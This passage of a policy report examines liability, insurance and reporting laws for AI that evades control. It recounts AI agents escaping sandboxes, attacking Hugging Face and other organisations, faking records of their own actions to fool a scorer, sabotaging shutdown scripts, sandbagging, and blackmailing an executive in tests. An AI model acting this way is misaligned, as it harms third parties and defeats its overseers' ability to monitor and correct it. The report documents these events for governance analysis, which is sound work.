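But Trout did not expect the market to produce useful insurance by itself, since ordinary policies typically exclude catastrophes. He proposed a mandate that would cover only catastrophic risks and lead the major developers to form one specialised insurer, ideally a mutual, owned by its policyholders. Each developer would then have a financial interest in the others' precautions. The mandate would also ban pure captives, insurers owned by the company they insure, because they do not bring in anyone more cautious than the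 company itself. Trout works for a company that sells AI insurance, though it did not fund the research.

Requiring developers to carry insurance would sacrifice some of the advantages of liability. Weil admits that his version of this mandate is partly an advance rule. An insurer could stop a model that had hurt nobody by refusing to cover it, and legislators would need capability tests to decide how much cover each model required. The main difference from a licence is that the insurer making the decision would lose money if it were too lenient and a customer if it were too strict.

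The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 made American nuclear reactor operators buy insurance but capped their liability. Van der Merwe and colleagues suggested it as a possible model for AI. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) says that a similar cap might persuade AI laboratories to accept rigorous safety standards, but notes that it would not limit the harm itself. Weil rejects the idea because engineers know how to make reactors safe, while nobody yet knows how to make arbitrarily capable AI safe. A cap would help victims collect some money quickly, but it would legally shield the developer from damages above that amount.

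### Protection from lawsuits in exchange for oversight

Dean Ball proposed another trade in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025), written while he was a fellow at Fathom and other institutions. The government would authorise several private bodies to set safety standards and check whether developers met them. Developers could choose whether to join, and those that passed would be protected from tort claims over their customers' misuse of their models.

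Ball thought a single government regulator would adapt too slowly, and he wanted different private approaches to compete. He limited the protection for certified developers to tort claims because he was mainly concerned with physical harm and loss of property, so they could still face claims under civil-rights or consumer-protection law.

Schwartzstein and Shleifer (2013) made an economic argument for such a trade in *An Activity-Generating Theory of Regulation*. Courts make mistakes, so even a careful company can't be sure it will win a lawsuit. This may discourage it from doing something that would benefit society more than it benefits the company. A government can reduce the uncertainty by setting a standard in advance. They concluded that meeting the standard should protect a company from lawsuits entirely in some situations and only reduce what it pays in others.

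Developers might choose the most lenient private body, as banks did with credit-rating agencies. Ball's safeguards against this include government oversight of the private bodies, which could lose their authorisation if they ignored violations, and no protection for developers that behave recklessly.

Shavell's analysis suggests a further problem. When companies face both a standard and lawsuits, the riskiest ones have a reason to do more than the standard requires, but a certified developer would lose that reason for misuse. If a new kind of attack appeared a month after its inspection, the developer could wait for the private body to update the standard before responding. Ball would presumably answer that competing private bodies could update their standards faster than courts decide cases.

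Sacks and Trout object for other reasons. Sacks dismissed the idea that AI companies need an approval process that overrides product liability. His objection counts against any such trade, though he was criticising Anthropic and OpenAI, not Ball. Trout listed Ball's scheme among market-based proposals that he thought needlessly recreated what already exists, since insurers already have experience and established regulators.

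Ball's trade would also do less about evasion of control than about misuse. A private body could require better containment, and Ball wanted to encourage research on controlling models, among other safeguards. But a developer whose model escaped during its own test would have no customer to blame, so the liability protection would not apply and the victim could still sue.

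## What models have done in tests and outside them

In 2026, models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta evaded control and entered other organisations' computers without permission. The developers did not notice several of these intrusions for days or months. Nobody yet knows whether a model would try to escape for its own sake, or whether it could stay out of reach if it did escape. Until July, most of the evidence on such questions came from staged tests.

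### Deception and shutdown in tests

In mid-2025 Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies dangerous behaviour in AI, gave several models easy maths problems to solve on a computer they could control. Partway through, the models saw a message that asking for the next problem would trigger a shutdown. OpenAI's o3 sabotaged the shutdown script in 79 of 100 runs. When Palisade added an instruction to allow the shutdown, o3 still sabotaged the script in 7 of 100.

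Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda, of Google DeepMind, investigated this result in *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025). They noted that Palisade had told o3 both to finish the problems and to accept the shutdown, without saying which mattered more. When they told the models that the shutdown took priority, the sabotage stopped. Palisade later tested newer models and reported in *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models* (2025) that some of them, including Grok 4 and GPT-5, sometimes interfered with shutdown even when their instructions explicitly ruled it out.

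*Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), by Bronson Schoen and colleagues from Apollo Research and OpenAI, tested for deception by counting how often models secretly broke a rule or hid relevant information from the people overseeing them. In one scenario, the model came across a document saying that it would not be deployed if it did too well on a chemistry test, and it sometimes gave wrong answers on purpose. Across the tests, o3 acted covertly 13% of the time. Special training cut this to 0.4%, but the trained model also wrote more often that it was probably being tested, so it may have behaved better partly because it thought it was being tested.

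Aengus Lynch and colleagues, in Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), put 16 models in charge of email at an invented company. The emails showed that an executive planned to replace the model that afternoon and that he was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 threatened to reveal the affair in 96% of runs. In a 2024 Apollo test, OpenAI's o1 tried to disable its monitoring in 5% of runs. All of these models are now out of date.

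*Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), by Christopher Summerfield and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, is the most thorough criticism of this research. It compares the research to attempts in the 1970s to teach apes sign language. Researchers were excited when a chimpanzee signed "water" and "bird" at a swan, but she may have been naming the water and the bird separately. The paper argues that researchers studying AI deception similarly rely on anecdotes, often without a control condition, and describe models in words that assume human motives.

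The critics are right that the rates are weak evidence of how often a model would resist shutdown in an office, since rewriting an instruction cut one of them from 79% to 7% to zero. The blackmail scenario was also designed to leave the model almost no way out except blackmail. But artificial tests can make models look safer than they are. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive in 55% of the runs in which it wrote that the situation was real, and in 7% of those in which it wrote that it was being tested.

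The tests were better evidence of what models could do than of what they would do unasked. *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident*, by Covino, Mittelsteadt and O'Brien, reports that Claude Mythos Preview broke out of its sandbox when a simulated user told it to, but did not go on to attack anyone. The tests had not produced a case in which a model broke out without being told to.

### The warning signs at OpenAI

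The first warning came on 8 May 2026, according to the technical report that OpenAI published in August. An agent in training was given a spreadsheet task that was impossible because it required files from the internet and the agent had no internet access. The agent tried to get online by attacking an internal server that agents used to install software, but failed. Four days later, another agent that lacked a file left a note on the same server asking other agents to upload it. Others found the note and added their own, using the server as a message board even though OpenAI had meant the agents to work separately.

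By 26 May, agents had used the server to reach the internet. An OpenAI team noticed the message board and the forbidden access around that time, but the managers who handled later alerts did not realise how important the board was.

In late June OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test in which a model must use a particular flaw to break into a program and bring back a hidden piece of text as proof. On 26 June agents taking this test made themselves administrators of the software server. A monitoring tool raised an alert the next day. Staff traced it to the test and saw that the agents were using the server as a message board and as a way to move through the network. The on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop.

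It went on until 4 July, when the agents' traffic crashed the server. Investigators then found an administrator account that no employee had created. They rebuilt the server, which also happened to erase the message board, and reported the flaw to the company that made the software. Testing resumed on 7 July.

### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym. Some ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model the public could already use, and others on an internal research model trained to be unusually persistent. The company had switched off the filters that stop customers from using its models for hacking, to measure everything the models could do.

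On 8 July agents got back onto the internet through the server, and one of them set up a new message board. On 9 July two agents took full control of the virtual machines that their sandboxes ran on, and one of them then got around OpenAI's network controls by exploiting the server. On 10 July an agent found 14 Hugging Face users' credentials exposed on the public internet and posted them for the other agents.

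The intrusion proper began on 11 July, when an agent uploaded a dataset designed to make Hugging Face's servers expose their own files. By that afternoon, agents were running commands on those servers. In less than 13 hours, they went from controlling part of one server to having administrator-level access to several server clusters.

The agents ran their own code on 41 production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. They also took passwords and keys for Hugging Face's cloud accounts and internal messaging, along with some private data, much of it connected with hacking tests. One agent altered a private repository, but the change never reached the live service. About 1,200 agents used the message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Many of their runs ended at the same moment early on 12 July, and outside investigators could not establish why. Hugging Face shut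 out the rest on 13 July.

Three days later, Hugging Face announced in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that an autonomous system of AI agents had attacked it. The company had logged more than 17,000 of the attacker's actions and found no tampering with its public models, but it did not know whose model was responsible. OpenAI had turned off its safety filters for the attacker, but the filters on commercial AI models blocked Hugging Face's staff when they tried to analyse the attack, so they used GLM-5.2, a model with published weights that they could run themselves.

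OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July as a customer, to ask whether its data was safe. It still did not know that its own agents were involved. The agents had meanwhile turned back to OpenAI's research systems, where they gained administrator access to a cluster and could read 956 stored secrets, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*. Some of those secrets were credentials for the company's security monitoring.

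On 19 July, an alert about this activity finally led OpenAI to investigate. The next day its staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them after the attack. OpenAI stopped the tests and made its role public on 21 July. In that first statement, OpenAI (2026) described the models as "hyperfocused" on solving ExploitGym.

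### Why the agents did it

OpenAI let three outside researchers examine the agents' behaviour. Two were from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and one was from Redwood Research, which studies how to control them. They spent six days at the company and had about 1,300 transcripts, which included the reasoning that the agents wrote out before acting. They published their results in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026).

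Many of the agents had tasks that nobody could have solved. OpenAI's models had never produced a correct answer to 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board came from those 198. Within four hours, according to Greenblatt (2026), the agents had found a way to cheat on every task by working out the hidden flag without breaking into anything.

The agents did not simply hand in the flag, because some of them had read the research paper on ExploitGym and concluded that the scorer would also check how they got it. OpenAI's version of the test made no such check, so they could have had full marks at once. Instead they spent days looking for a way to make their cheating look legitimate, and that search led to the attack on Hugging Face. Of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour, 97 mentioned wanting access to the scorer or information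 about it. In its first statement, OpenAI said the models were after the answers, but that was at best a secondary motive for most of them.

The agents had instructions to use only the specified flaw, and many wrote that Hugging Face was outside the scope of their task. One noted that the attack was out of scope but reasoned that it should continue because the task was impossible and its peers were already taking part. Of the 533 agents that had been active on the board for some hours before the attack, more than 90% took part. Across all the transcripts, between three and six agents considered alerting a human, and none did.

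A few agents refused, but most of their objections made little practical difference. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) quotes one agent that called the attack "clearly unethical" and stayed out. When another proposed emailing the owner of a private dataset to ask for access, a third vetoed the email as social engineering (manipulating a person to get into a system).

Training probably made the behaviour more likely. In one exercise, an agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. It found a flaw that let it copy the original and received a high reward. OpenAI found that agents searched for such flaws more often as one training run went on. It also thinks that rewarding agents for teamwork in other exercises got them into the habit of looking for others to work with.

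Wijk and colleagues also looked for deception and found that in about 7% of the transcripts, an agent had faked part of the record of its own actions, so that it appeared to run one command while it ran another. The faking they found was small in scale, and the agents' stated purpose was always to fool the automatic scorer. The agents seldom wrote about hiding from people, though one gave an innocent-sounding description of a malicious change it proposed to Hugging Face's code.

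That last finding deserves less confidence than the others. The three people studying the text had too much to read, so they used GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack, to analyse most of it. They noticed that it tended to adopt the point of view of the agent it was reading about, and they could not rule out that it had misled them. OpenAI also limited the study to 26 June to 13 July, which left out the early signs in May and the later break-in to its own systems. The terms of the study excluded how well OpenAI's safeguards and response had worked. Alabama's attorney general has since subpoenaed the company on that subject.

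### Intrusions by other models

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search the records of its own hacking tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models had broken into three organisations' systems, the first in April. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access. That was false because Anthropic and Irregular, the firm that supplied the test environment, had misunderstood each other about the setup.

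The three models reacted differently to signs that their targets were real. Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as the invented one in the exercise, taking credentials and reaching a database with several hundred rows of live data. In all four runs where this happened, it eventually wrote that the system was real but continued anyway.

Mythos 5 put a malicious software package on a public registry, where 15 real systems downloaded and ran it within about an hour. It had written early on that doing this on the real internet would be "NOT okay", but then persuaded itself that it was in a simulation, partly because the computers' clocks gave the year as 2026. One of the 15 systems belonged to a security company, and Mythos 5 used credentials from it to get further into the company's systems. An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one, but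 stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

Anthropic considers these cases closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' alignment, because the models were doing what the test asked based on false information. That is a fair description of most of what Mythos 5 did. It fits Opus 4.7 less well, because that model had corrected the false belief and continued anyway.

The intrusions came from six of the 141,006 runs that Anthropic reviewed. That is about one in 23,500, too rare for a test of a few hundred runs to find reliably.

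Meta disclosed a similar case in early August. According to the company's statement in The Star's *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026), a mistake by Irregular gave one of Meta's models internet access, and the model then exploited a flaw in another organisation's service. Senator Blunt Rochester's letter to Meta (2026) identified the model as Muse Spark 1.1. Irregular said the problem was the same one Anthropic had reported and involved no "sandbox escape or a sophisticated cyber action" (Security Affairs, *Meta AI Model Hacked a Company During Testing*).

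On 28 July the UK AI Security Institute noticed unusual transfers of data from a hacking test and contained them within about an hour, according to CIR Magazine's *AI agents cross test boundaries in govt assessment*. Agents had taken unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. OpenAI reports that the institute identified 19 such events, two involving GPT-5.6 Sol and the rest involving another laboratory's models. The institute had deliberately given the agents internet access, so none had escaped from a sandbox. But it wrote that it had never seen risks from autonomy and deception appear so clearly in the real world without specific prompting.

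The Australian case is the most informative of these, because the agent's task had nothing to do with hacking. OpenAI researchers had asked an internal model about public spending on medicine. On 18 June, the model was blocked by a government website that publishes statistics on Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. According to Qazinform's *AI agent hacks government website for first time*, the model got around the block, opened non-public files and wrote its own files to the server.

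The Tribune's *In world’s 1st, AI agent hacks Australian health portal* quotes a statement in which OpenAI said that its models "took actions we did not intend" while looking up answers. According to OpenAI, the agent saw aggregate statistics and internal file names, but the company found no evidence of access to patient records. OpenAI learned of the intrusion in August but did not tell Australian officials until 10 September, in a message to a public mailbox. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made the intrusion public on 23 September.

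There are probably other cases that nobody has disclosed. Mission Local mentions a Reuters report that OpenAI's agents hijacked a German website in May. It also says California officials thought the Hugging Face attack itself fell below the state's threshold for mandatory reporting. By late summer METR had recorded 44 cases in which leading companies' agents escaped from tests, made up results or did something their users did not want, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.

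### What the incidents prove

The attack on Hugging Face meets the definition of evasion of control. The agents acted outside OpenAI's limits without anyone directing them to, and OpenAI did not connect them with the attack until nine days after it began. Covino and colleagues call it the first publicly disclosed and verified case in which AI models carried out an entire intrusion into an uninvolved third party's systems by themselves. Chinese state hackers had used Claude for espionage in 2025, but people directed that campaign. The intrusions by Anthropic's models in April came before the attack on Hugging Face, though nobody knew about them then.

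OpenAI could still end the attack, so it was not a loss of control in the sense that Bengio and colleagues use. The agents ran on OpenAI's computers and stopped when their runs ended or the company switched them off. Nobody was injured, and OpenAI found no effect on its customers' data.

There is also little sign that the agents went onto the internet to gain freedom for its own sake; they did it to pass a test. But the investigators' terms excluded whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, so the inquiry cannot settle the matter. The motive may not be important to a victim, because an agent that shut down a hospital's computers to improve its test score would do as much damage as one that did so out of malice.

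It is harder to say whether the agents achieved any lasting independence. No single agent lasted long, but later agents used what earlier ones left behind. The agent that started the July message board passed its notes to a successor with more computing time. On 19 July, agents running on a different model found a key that earlier agents had left in storage and used it to make themselves administrators again. The project therefore continued after the agents that began it were gone, until OpenAI decided to turn everything off.

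Sceptics see these events as evidence of careless testing more than of dangerous models. OpenAI had removed the safeguards, told the models to hack, and connected the sandbox to a server full of flaws. Experts at IBM, which sells security products, said in IBM's *AI hacking tests exposed an enterprise security problem* that the models were pursuing goals people had given them, under unusual conditions, and had not spontaneously decided to attack anyone. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* argues that only the attacker's speed and autonomy were new, and that the lessons for defenders are old ones, such as isolating any machine that runs untrusted code.

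OpenAI's later experiments support part of this. When it repeated ExploitGym with the instructions and software that its customers use, the models' tendency to attack outside infrastructure fell by a factor of more than 100. OpenAI also monitored the written reasoning of most of its internal coding agents, but not of the agents in these tests. It estimated that this monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face.

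The sceptics' point about safeguards is therefore a good one, but it is more reassuring about products than about laboratories, because developers have to remove some safeguards to find out what a model can do, and they will do it again with every stronger model. A hundredfold reduction might also not be enough. It would have left seven of the 700 agents that joined the attack, and a single agent found the credentials that the others used. But seven agents would have had far fewer partners to learn from, so the safeguards might have reduced the activity by more than a hundredfold.

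The objection that the models were told to hack is weaker. OpenAI told them to attack one program through one flaw, and before they attacked Hugging Face, they wrote that it was off limits. Nobody told the Australian agent to hack anything. The first agent to attack OpenAI's software server, in May, was trying to fill in a spreadsheet.

A better sandbox would have stopped these agents, and Anthropic's and Meta's models got out through a connection that should not have existed. But OpenAI's agents got out through flaws unknown to the software's maker, and they found new ones after OpenAI had fixed the first. To rely on security alone, a developer would have to keep finding flaws faster than its models do. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers do not expect better security alone to prevent such incidents as agents become more capable.

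### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

None of these incidents came close to a catastrophe, so estimating the chance of one still requires judgment. Anthropic claimed that, as of July 2026, the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low. METR examined that claim in its *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published on 20 October.

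METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. It put less weight on the company's safeguards and alignment training. METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would notice if the risk rose.

People who would wait for demonstrated harm can cite METR's conclusion, since it agreed that the risk was low. Its reasoning helps them much less, because it attributed the low risk to the model's limited capability rather than to good safeguards. Good safeguards might also work for the next model, but Anthropic and its competitors are working to remove the limits on capability. METR also saw examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version, and they led it to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence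 suggested.

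## Whether a statute can define evasion of control

When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, California already had a law in force that mentioned AI models evading their developers' control. State officials nevertheless concluded that OpenAI did not have to report the attack. Legislators have been trying since 2023 to define evasion of control in law, and most of their difficulty comes from deciding whether a law should cover what a model might do or only what it has already done.

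### The wording from 2023 to 2027

President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI required companies to tell the federal government about any "dual-use foundation model" they were developing. It defined these as broadly capable models that could seriously threaten security, the economy or public health, whether or not they had caused any harm. One of the order's three examples was a model "permitting the evasion of human control or oversight through means of deception or obfuscation". A model with the underlying ability was covered even if it had safeguards.

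The Commerce Department had not yet worked out how to measure that ability, so in the meantime the order covered any model that took more than 10^26 operations to train. With this threshold, nobody had to decide whether a particular model could evade control. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. By that July, only China and the European Union had made incident reporting mandatory for general-purpose AI, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025).

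New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025 with a broader definition of an incident than California's SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026. The bill would have required companies to report a model that acted on its own without a user's request, if this gave clear evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* describes this version, which had fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated a weaker version, which became law with California's definition and fines of up to $1 million and $3 million.

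Illinois followed with SB 315 in July 2026. Arnold and Llerena (2026) write in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that California, New York and Illinois define a reportable incident identically. The New York and Illinois laws take effect at the start of 2027 and give developers 72 hours to report, while California gives them 15 days.

The European Union's code of practice, published in July 2025, defines "loss of control" as the risk of "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". This is also a possibility, and companies that sign the code must assess it before they release a model. The code is voluntary, but signing it is the simplest way to show compliance with the AI Act. OpenAI and Anthropic have both signed.

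The Act itself separately requires developers of the most powerful models to report "serious incidents" to the EU's AI Office "without undue delay" (quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*). DLA Piper (2025) lists what counts as serious: a death or serious harm to health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of rules that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The list does not mention control.

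| Law | Key words | Possibility or event | Duty | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 executive order (revoked) | "evasion of human control or oversight" | Possibility | Tell the federal government about training, security and test results | None in the order itself |
| SB 53, "catastrophic risk" | "Evading the control of its frontier developer or user" | Possibility | Publish a safety framework, follow it and disclose risk assessments | $1 million per violation |
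| SB 53, "critical safety incident" | "Loss of control" that causes death or injury, or certain kinds of deception | Event | Report within 15 days | $1 million per violation |
| RAISE Act and SB 315 | Same definition of an incident | Event | Report within 72 hours | $1 million for a first violation in New York |
| EU code of practice | "Loss of control" | Possibility | Assess and reduce the risk | None in the code; fines under the AI Act |
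| EU AI Act, "serious incident" | No mention of control | Event | Report without undue delay | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |

The AI Office gained its enforcement powers over these developers on 2 August 2026, three weeks after the attack, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. OpenAI reported the attack to the office. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) explains that it is unclear whether OpenAI had to, because the attack arguably caused none of the listed harms. The European Commission has said that serious incidents include cybersecurity breaches, but its guidance is not binding.

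Lawyers also disagree about whether the AI Act covers a model that is still being tested. In Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, a Commission official said the rules will not be applied during testing but will be applied if a model leaves the test and affects the EU market, as the Commission thinks happened with Hugging Face. On that reading, a developer could become subject to the Act because of something its model did without the developer's knowledge.

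### The two uses of the idea in SB 53

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) first treats evasion of control as something that might happen, as part of its definition of catastrophic risk. The bill defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident involving one of three kinds of conduct. The model might give expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction; carry out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it; or evade the control of its developer or user.

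A developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a framework that explains how it decides whether a model poses these risks and what it will do about them. The framework must also cover models that get around oversight during internal use. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, the developer must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. The attorney general can seek a penalty if the developer does not follow its own framework, even if no harm has resulted.

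SB 53 does not define "evading the control", but this matters little for planning. An agent that spends $120 when its owner set a limit of $100 has literally evaded control. Developers do not have to plan for this under the statute, because it could not plausibly kill 50 people or cause $1 billion in damage. A developer can specify the details in its framework, and the state only has to prove that the developer broke its own written rules.

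Reports to the state depend on the other definition, that of a critical safety incident. Evasion of control alone would have been unworkable as a test there, because every agent that overspent would have been reportable. The legislature instead used "loss of control" and required that someone be hurt.

This was partly a political choice. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) lists changes made in response to the bill's opponents. One limited some types of incident to those that "actually result in harm". Others cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and removed the attorney general's power to adjust which developers the law covered.

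The section on whistleblowers keeps a slightly wider definition, under which tampering with a model's weights counts as an incident even if it damages only property. Smaller companies that train frontier models must also report incidents, but the act penalizes only the large developers for failing to do so.

### The attack on Hugging Face under California's definition

A critical safety incident can take four forms. Days after OpenAI's disclosure, Arnold and Llerena found that three of them require actual harm.

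One is unauthorised access to, or alteration or theft of, a frontier model's weights that results in death or bodily injury. This does not apply because OpenAI's agents injured nobody, regardless of what they reached.

Another is harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised. The agents' conduct fits this description, because they carried out a cyberattack without human oversight and evaded their developer's control, but the damage was far below the $1 billion threshold. The law counts damage to intangible property, which might include data, but not a fall in a company's share price.

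The third form is "Loss of control of a frontier model causing death or bodily injury". Again, nobody was injured, so lawyers would not need to settle the arguable question of whether OpenAI had lost control of agents that it could switch off but did not know were attacking anyone.

That leaves deception, the only form that requires no harm. It has three conditions, and an incident must meet all of them.

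The model must have used "deceptive techniques against the frontier developer to subvert the controls or monitoring". Arnold and Llerena thought the agents might have done this, but the facts public in July also fitted a simpler explanation, that the agents used every available means to finish a task. The case for deception became stronger in August, when Wijk and colleagues reported that some agents had faked records of their own actions. But the agents' stated target was the automatic scorer, and OpenAI could argue that a scorer grades a model and does not control or monitor it. The agents did get past OpenAI's network controls, but they did so by exploiting software flaws, which is not obviously deception.

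The deception must also have happened "outside of the context of an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior". KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reported that the law "expressly excludes" the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena read the exclusion more narrowly, and the text supports them. The exclusion appears only in the deception clause, so it does not affect the other three forms of incident. "This behavior" refers to the deception that the clause describes. OpenAI designed its test to find out whether models could break into a particular program, not whether they would deceive OpenAI. The exclusion would fit Apollo's tests much better, because Apollo's researchers were testing whether a model would secretly underperform.

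Two other parts of the act support the same reading. Courts must interpret the act liberally to achieve its purposes. The state's reporting form must also include a question about whether an incident involved internal use of a model, so legislators evidently expected some incidents to happen inside a company.

Finally, the deception must have occurred "in a manner that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk". Arnold and Llerena considered this the hardest condition to meet, because an intrusion that cost little money and hurt nobody falls far short of mass casualties. The state could reply that agents able to break into Hugging Face could do the same to a hospital. But the statute does not say what the risk must have increased from. A developer that had already rated its model as a dangerous hacker could argue that the attack demonstrated nothing new, and this excuse for not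 reporting would be stronger if the earlier assessment had been more alarming.

California's officials decided not to require a report. At a legislative hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, said that the attack "did not meet the threshold". A spokesperson for the office later told Mission Local that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". Snow's conclusion is defensible, but about two weeks later Wijk and colleagues published their evidence of faked records, which strengthens the case for requiring a report.

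### Triggers that come too late or are too hard to prove

If developers must report only after people die, the government will learn little from the reports, because it will already have heard about the deaths. Arnold and Llerena point out that mandatory reporting is meant to give officials information they would not otherwise have.

A trigger that depends on a model's abilities or intentions has the opposite problem, because a developer must find out whether its model deceived it before it knows whether it has to report, and the report is supposed to prompt that investigation. OpenAI found out on 20 July that its agents were responsible. If the attack had been reportable, California's 15-day limit would have ended on 4 August, and a 72-hour limit on 23 July. Wijk and colleagues did not publish their findings until 26 August, and those findings did not settle whether the agents had deceived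 OpenAI.

The deadline also runs from the day the developer discovers "the critical safety incident". A company could argue that it had discovered only a strange event, and that the deadline would start running only once it had established deception and increased risk. This gives companies an incentive not to investigate thoroughly.

Other incidents fit the definition even less well. Anthropic's Opus 4.7 wrote that its target was real and continued anyway, which was reckless, but it hid nothing from Anthropic. OpenAI's agent got into the Australian health-statistics website without hurting anyone. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes an Anthropic model that was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the practice version failed to load, the model found the real form on the State Department's website and submitted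 it there, filing 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August. The department processed none of them and said its systems were never compromised.

Fischer and Presta conclude that no such breakout has clearly met the states' definition. They add that Google took nearly two months to disclose that its Gemini model had hacked three companies during an outside laboratory's test, and disclosed it only after *The Wall Street Journal* asked about it.

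Defenders of a narrow definition reasonably worry that a broader one would produce too many reports. If, hypothetically, AI agents carried out 100 million tasks a day and exceeded their instructions in one of every 10,000, reporting each case would send the state 10,000 reports a day, and it could read hardly any of them. This is a reason not to require reports of every evasion, but the state could still require reports of serious ones. Anthropic's review of its own tests found intrusions in only six runs, and a state office could easily read that many reports.

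### Computation as a stand-in for capability

Since capability is hard to prove, legislators have mostly used the amount of computation in training to decide which models to cover. A common estimate for language models is

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where C is the number of operations, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens, or pieces of text, that the model learns from. A model with 1 trillion parameters and 17 trillion tokens would need about 6 × 10^12 × 1.7 × 10^13, or 1.02 × 10^26 operations, just over the threshold in SB 53. A developer can do this sum before it starts training, and nobody has to ask what the model intends.

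SB 53 also counts the computation used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. This matters more than it used to because developers now do much of their work at that stage. But the statute doesn't count the computation a model uses when it answers, so the objections of Leicht and of Ball and Ramakrishnan still apply.

A fixed computation threshold also covers more models every year. The Assembly committee cited a projection that by 2030 some models would use 10,000 times as much computation as those of 2023. If the largest model of 2023 took about 2 × 10^25 operations, the largest of 2030 would take about 2 × 10^29, or 2,000 times California's threshold.

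California's Department of Technology must review the definitions of "frontier model" and "frontier developer" every year, starting by 1 January 2027, and send recommendations to the legislature. The department has to consider whether a company could tell before training that the law would apply, whether the test is simple and whether outsiders could verify the answer. These criteria make it hard to replace the current test, the amount of computation used in training, with a better one. No company can know before training whether its model will be able to evade control, so the department will probably recommend a different computation threshold.

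The EU uses a computation threshold more flexibly. A model that takes more than 10^25 operations to train is presumed to pose systemic risk, but its developer can present evidence that it does not, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold because of its capabilities. This corrects some of the cases where the threshold wrongly includes a model or misses one, but officials still have to judge capabilities.

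Governor Newsom objected in his veto of SB 1047 that a law covering only the largest models "could give the public a false sense of security". A year later he signed SB 53, which uses the same threshold of 10^26 operations but, unlike SB 1047, mainly requires paperwork from developers who cross it.

Computation did not keep the July attack out of California's law either. Officials said that the incident did not qualify, and they did not cite the models' size. A count of operations also reveals very little about a model's propensities. OpenAI had trained one of the models to be unusually persistent, which probably affected its behaviour more than its size did.

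### Proposals to redraw the triggers

Arnold and Llerena want reporting to depend on what officials would learn. A developer would report an event that was unexpected, showed advanced abilities in a dangerous field such as biology or hacking, or exposed a failure of safety or security. It would report loss of control or stolen model weights even if nobody had been harmed. The visa applications would probably count as unexpected, although they did no damage. The weakness of this test is that only the company knows whether it expected an event.

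OpenAI has suggested wording that avoids the problem. According to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, the company wants SB 53 to cover conduct by models in training or testing that "could bypass a third party's security controls" and compromise confidential information. Investigators can usually tell from logs whether a model got past someone's security, without deciding whether it meant to deceive anyone. This wording would cover the attacks on Hugging Face and probably the intrusion in Australia.

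But OpenAI proposed it as something developers should monitor for, which would not oblige them to report it. OpenAI's wording also leaves out what models do to their own developers. OpenAI noticed in late May that its agents had reached the internet through an internal server, more than six weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. A report then would have been the most useful one of the year, but OpenAI's wording would not have required it unless the agents had also threatened someone else's systems.

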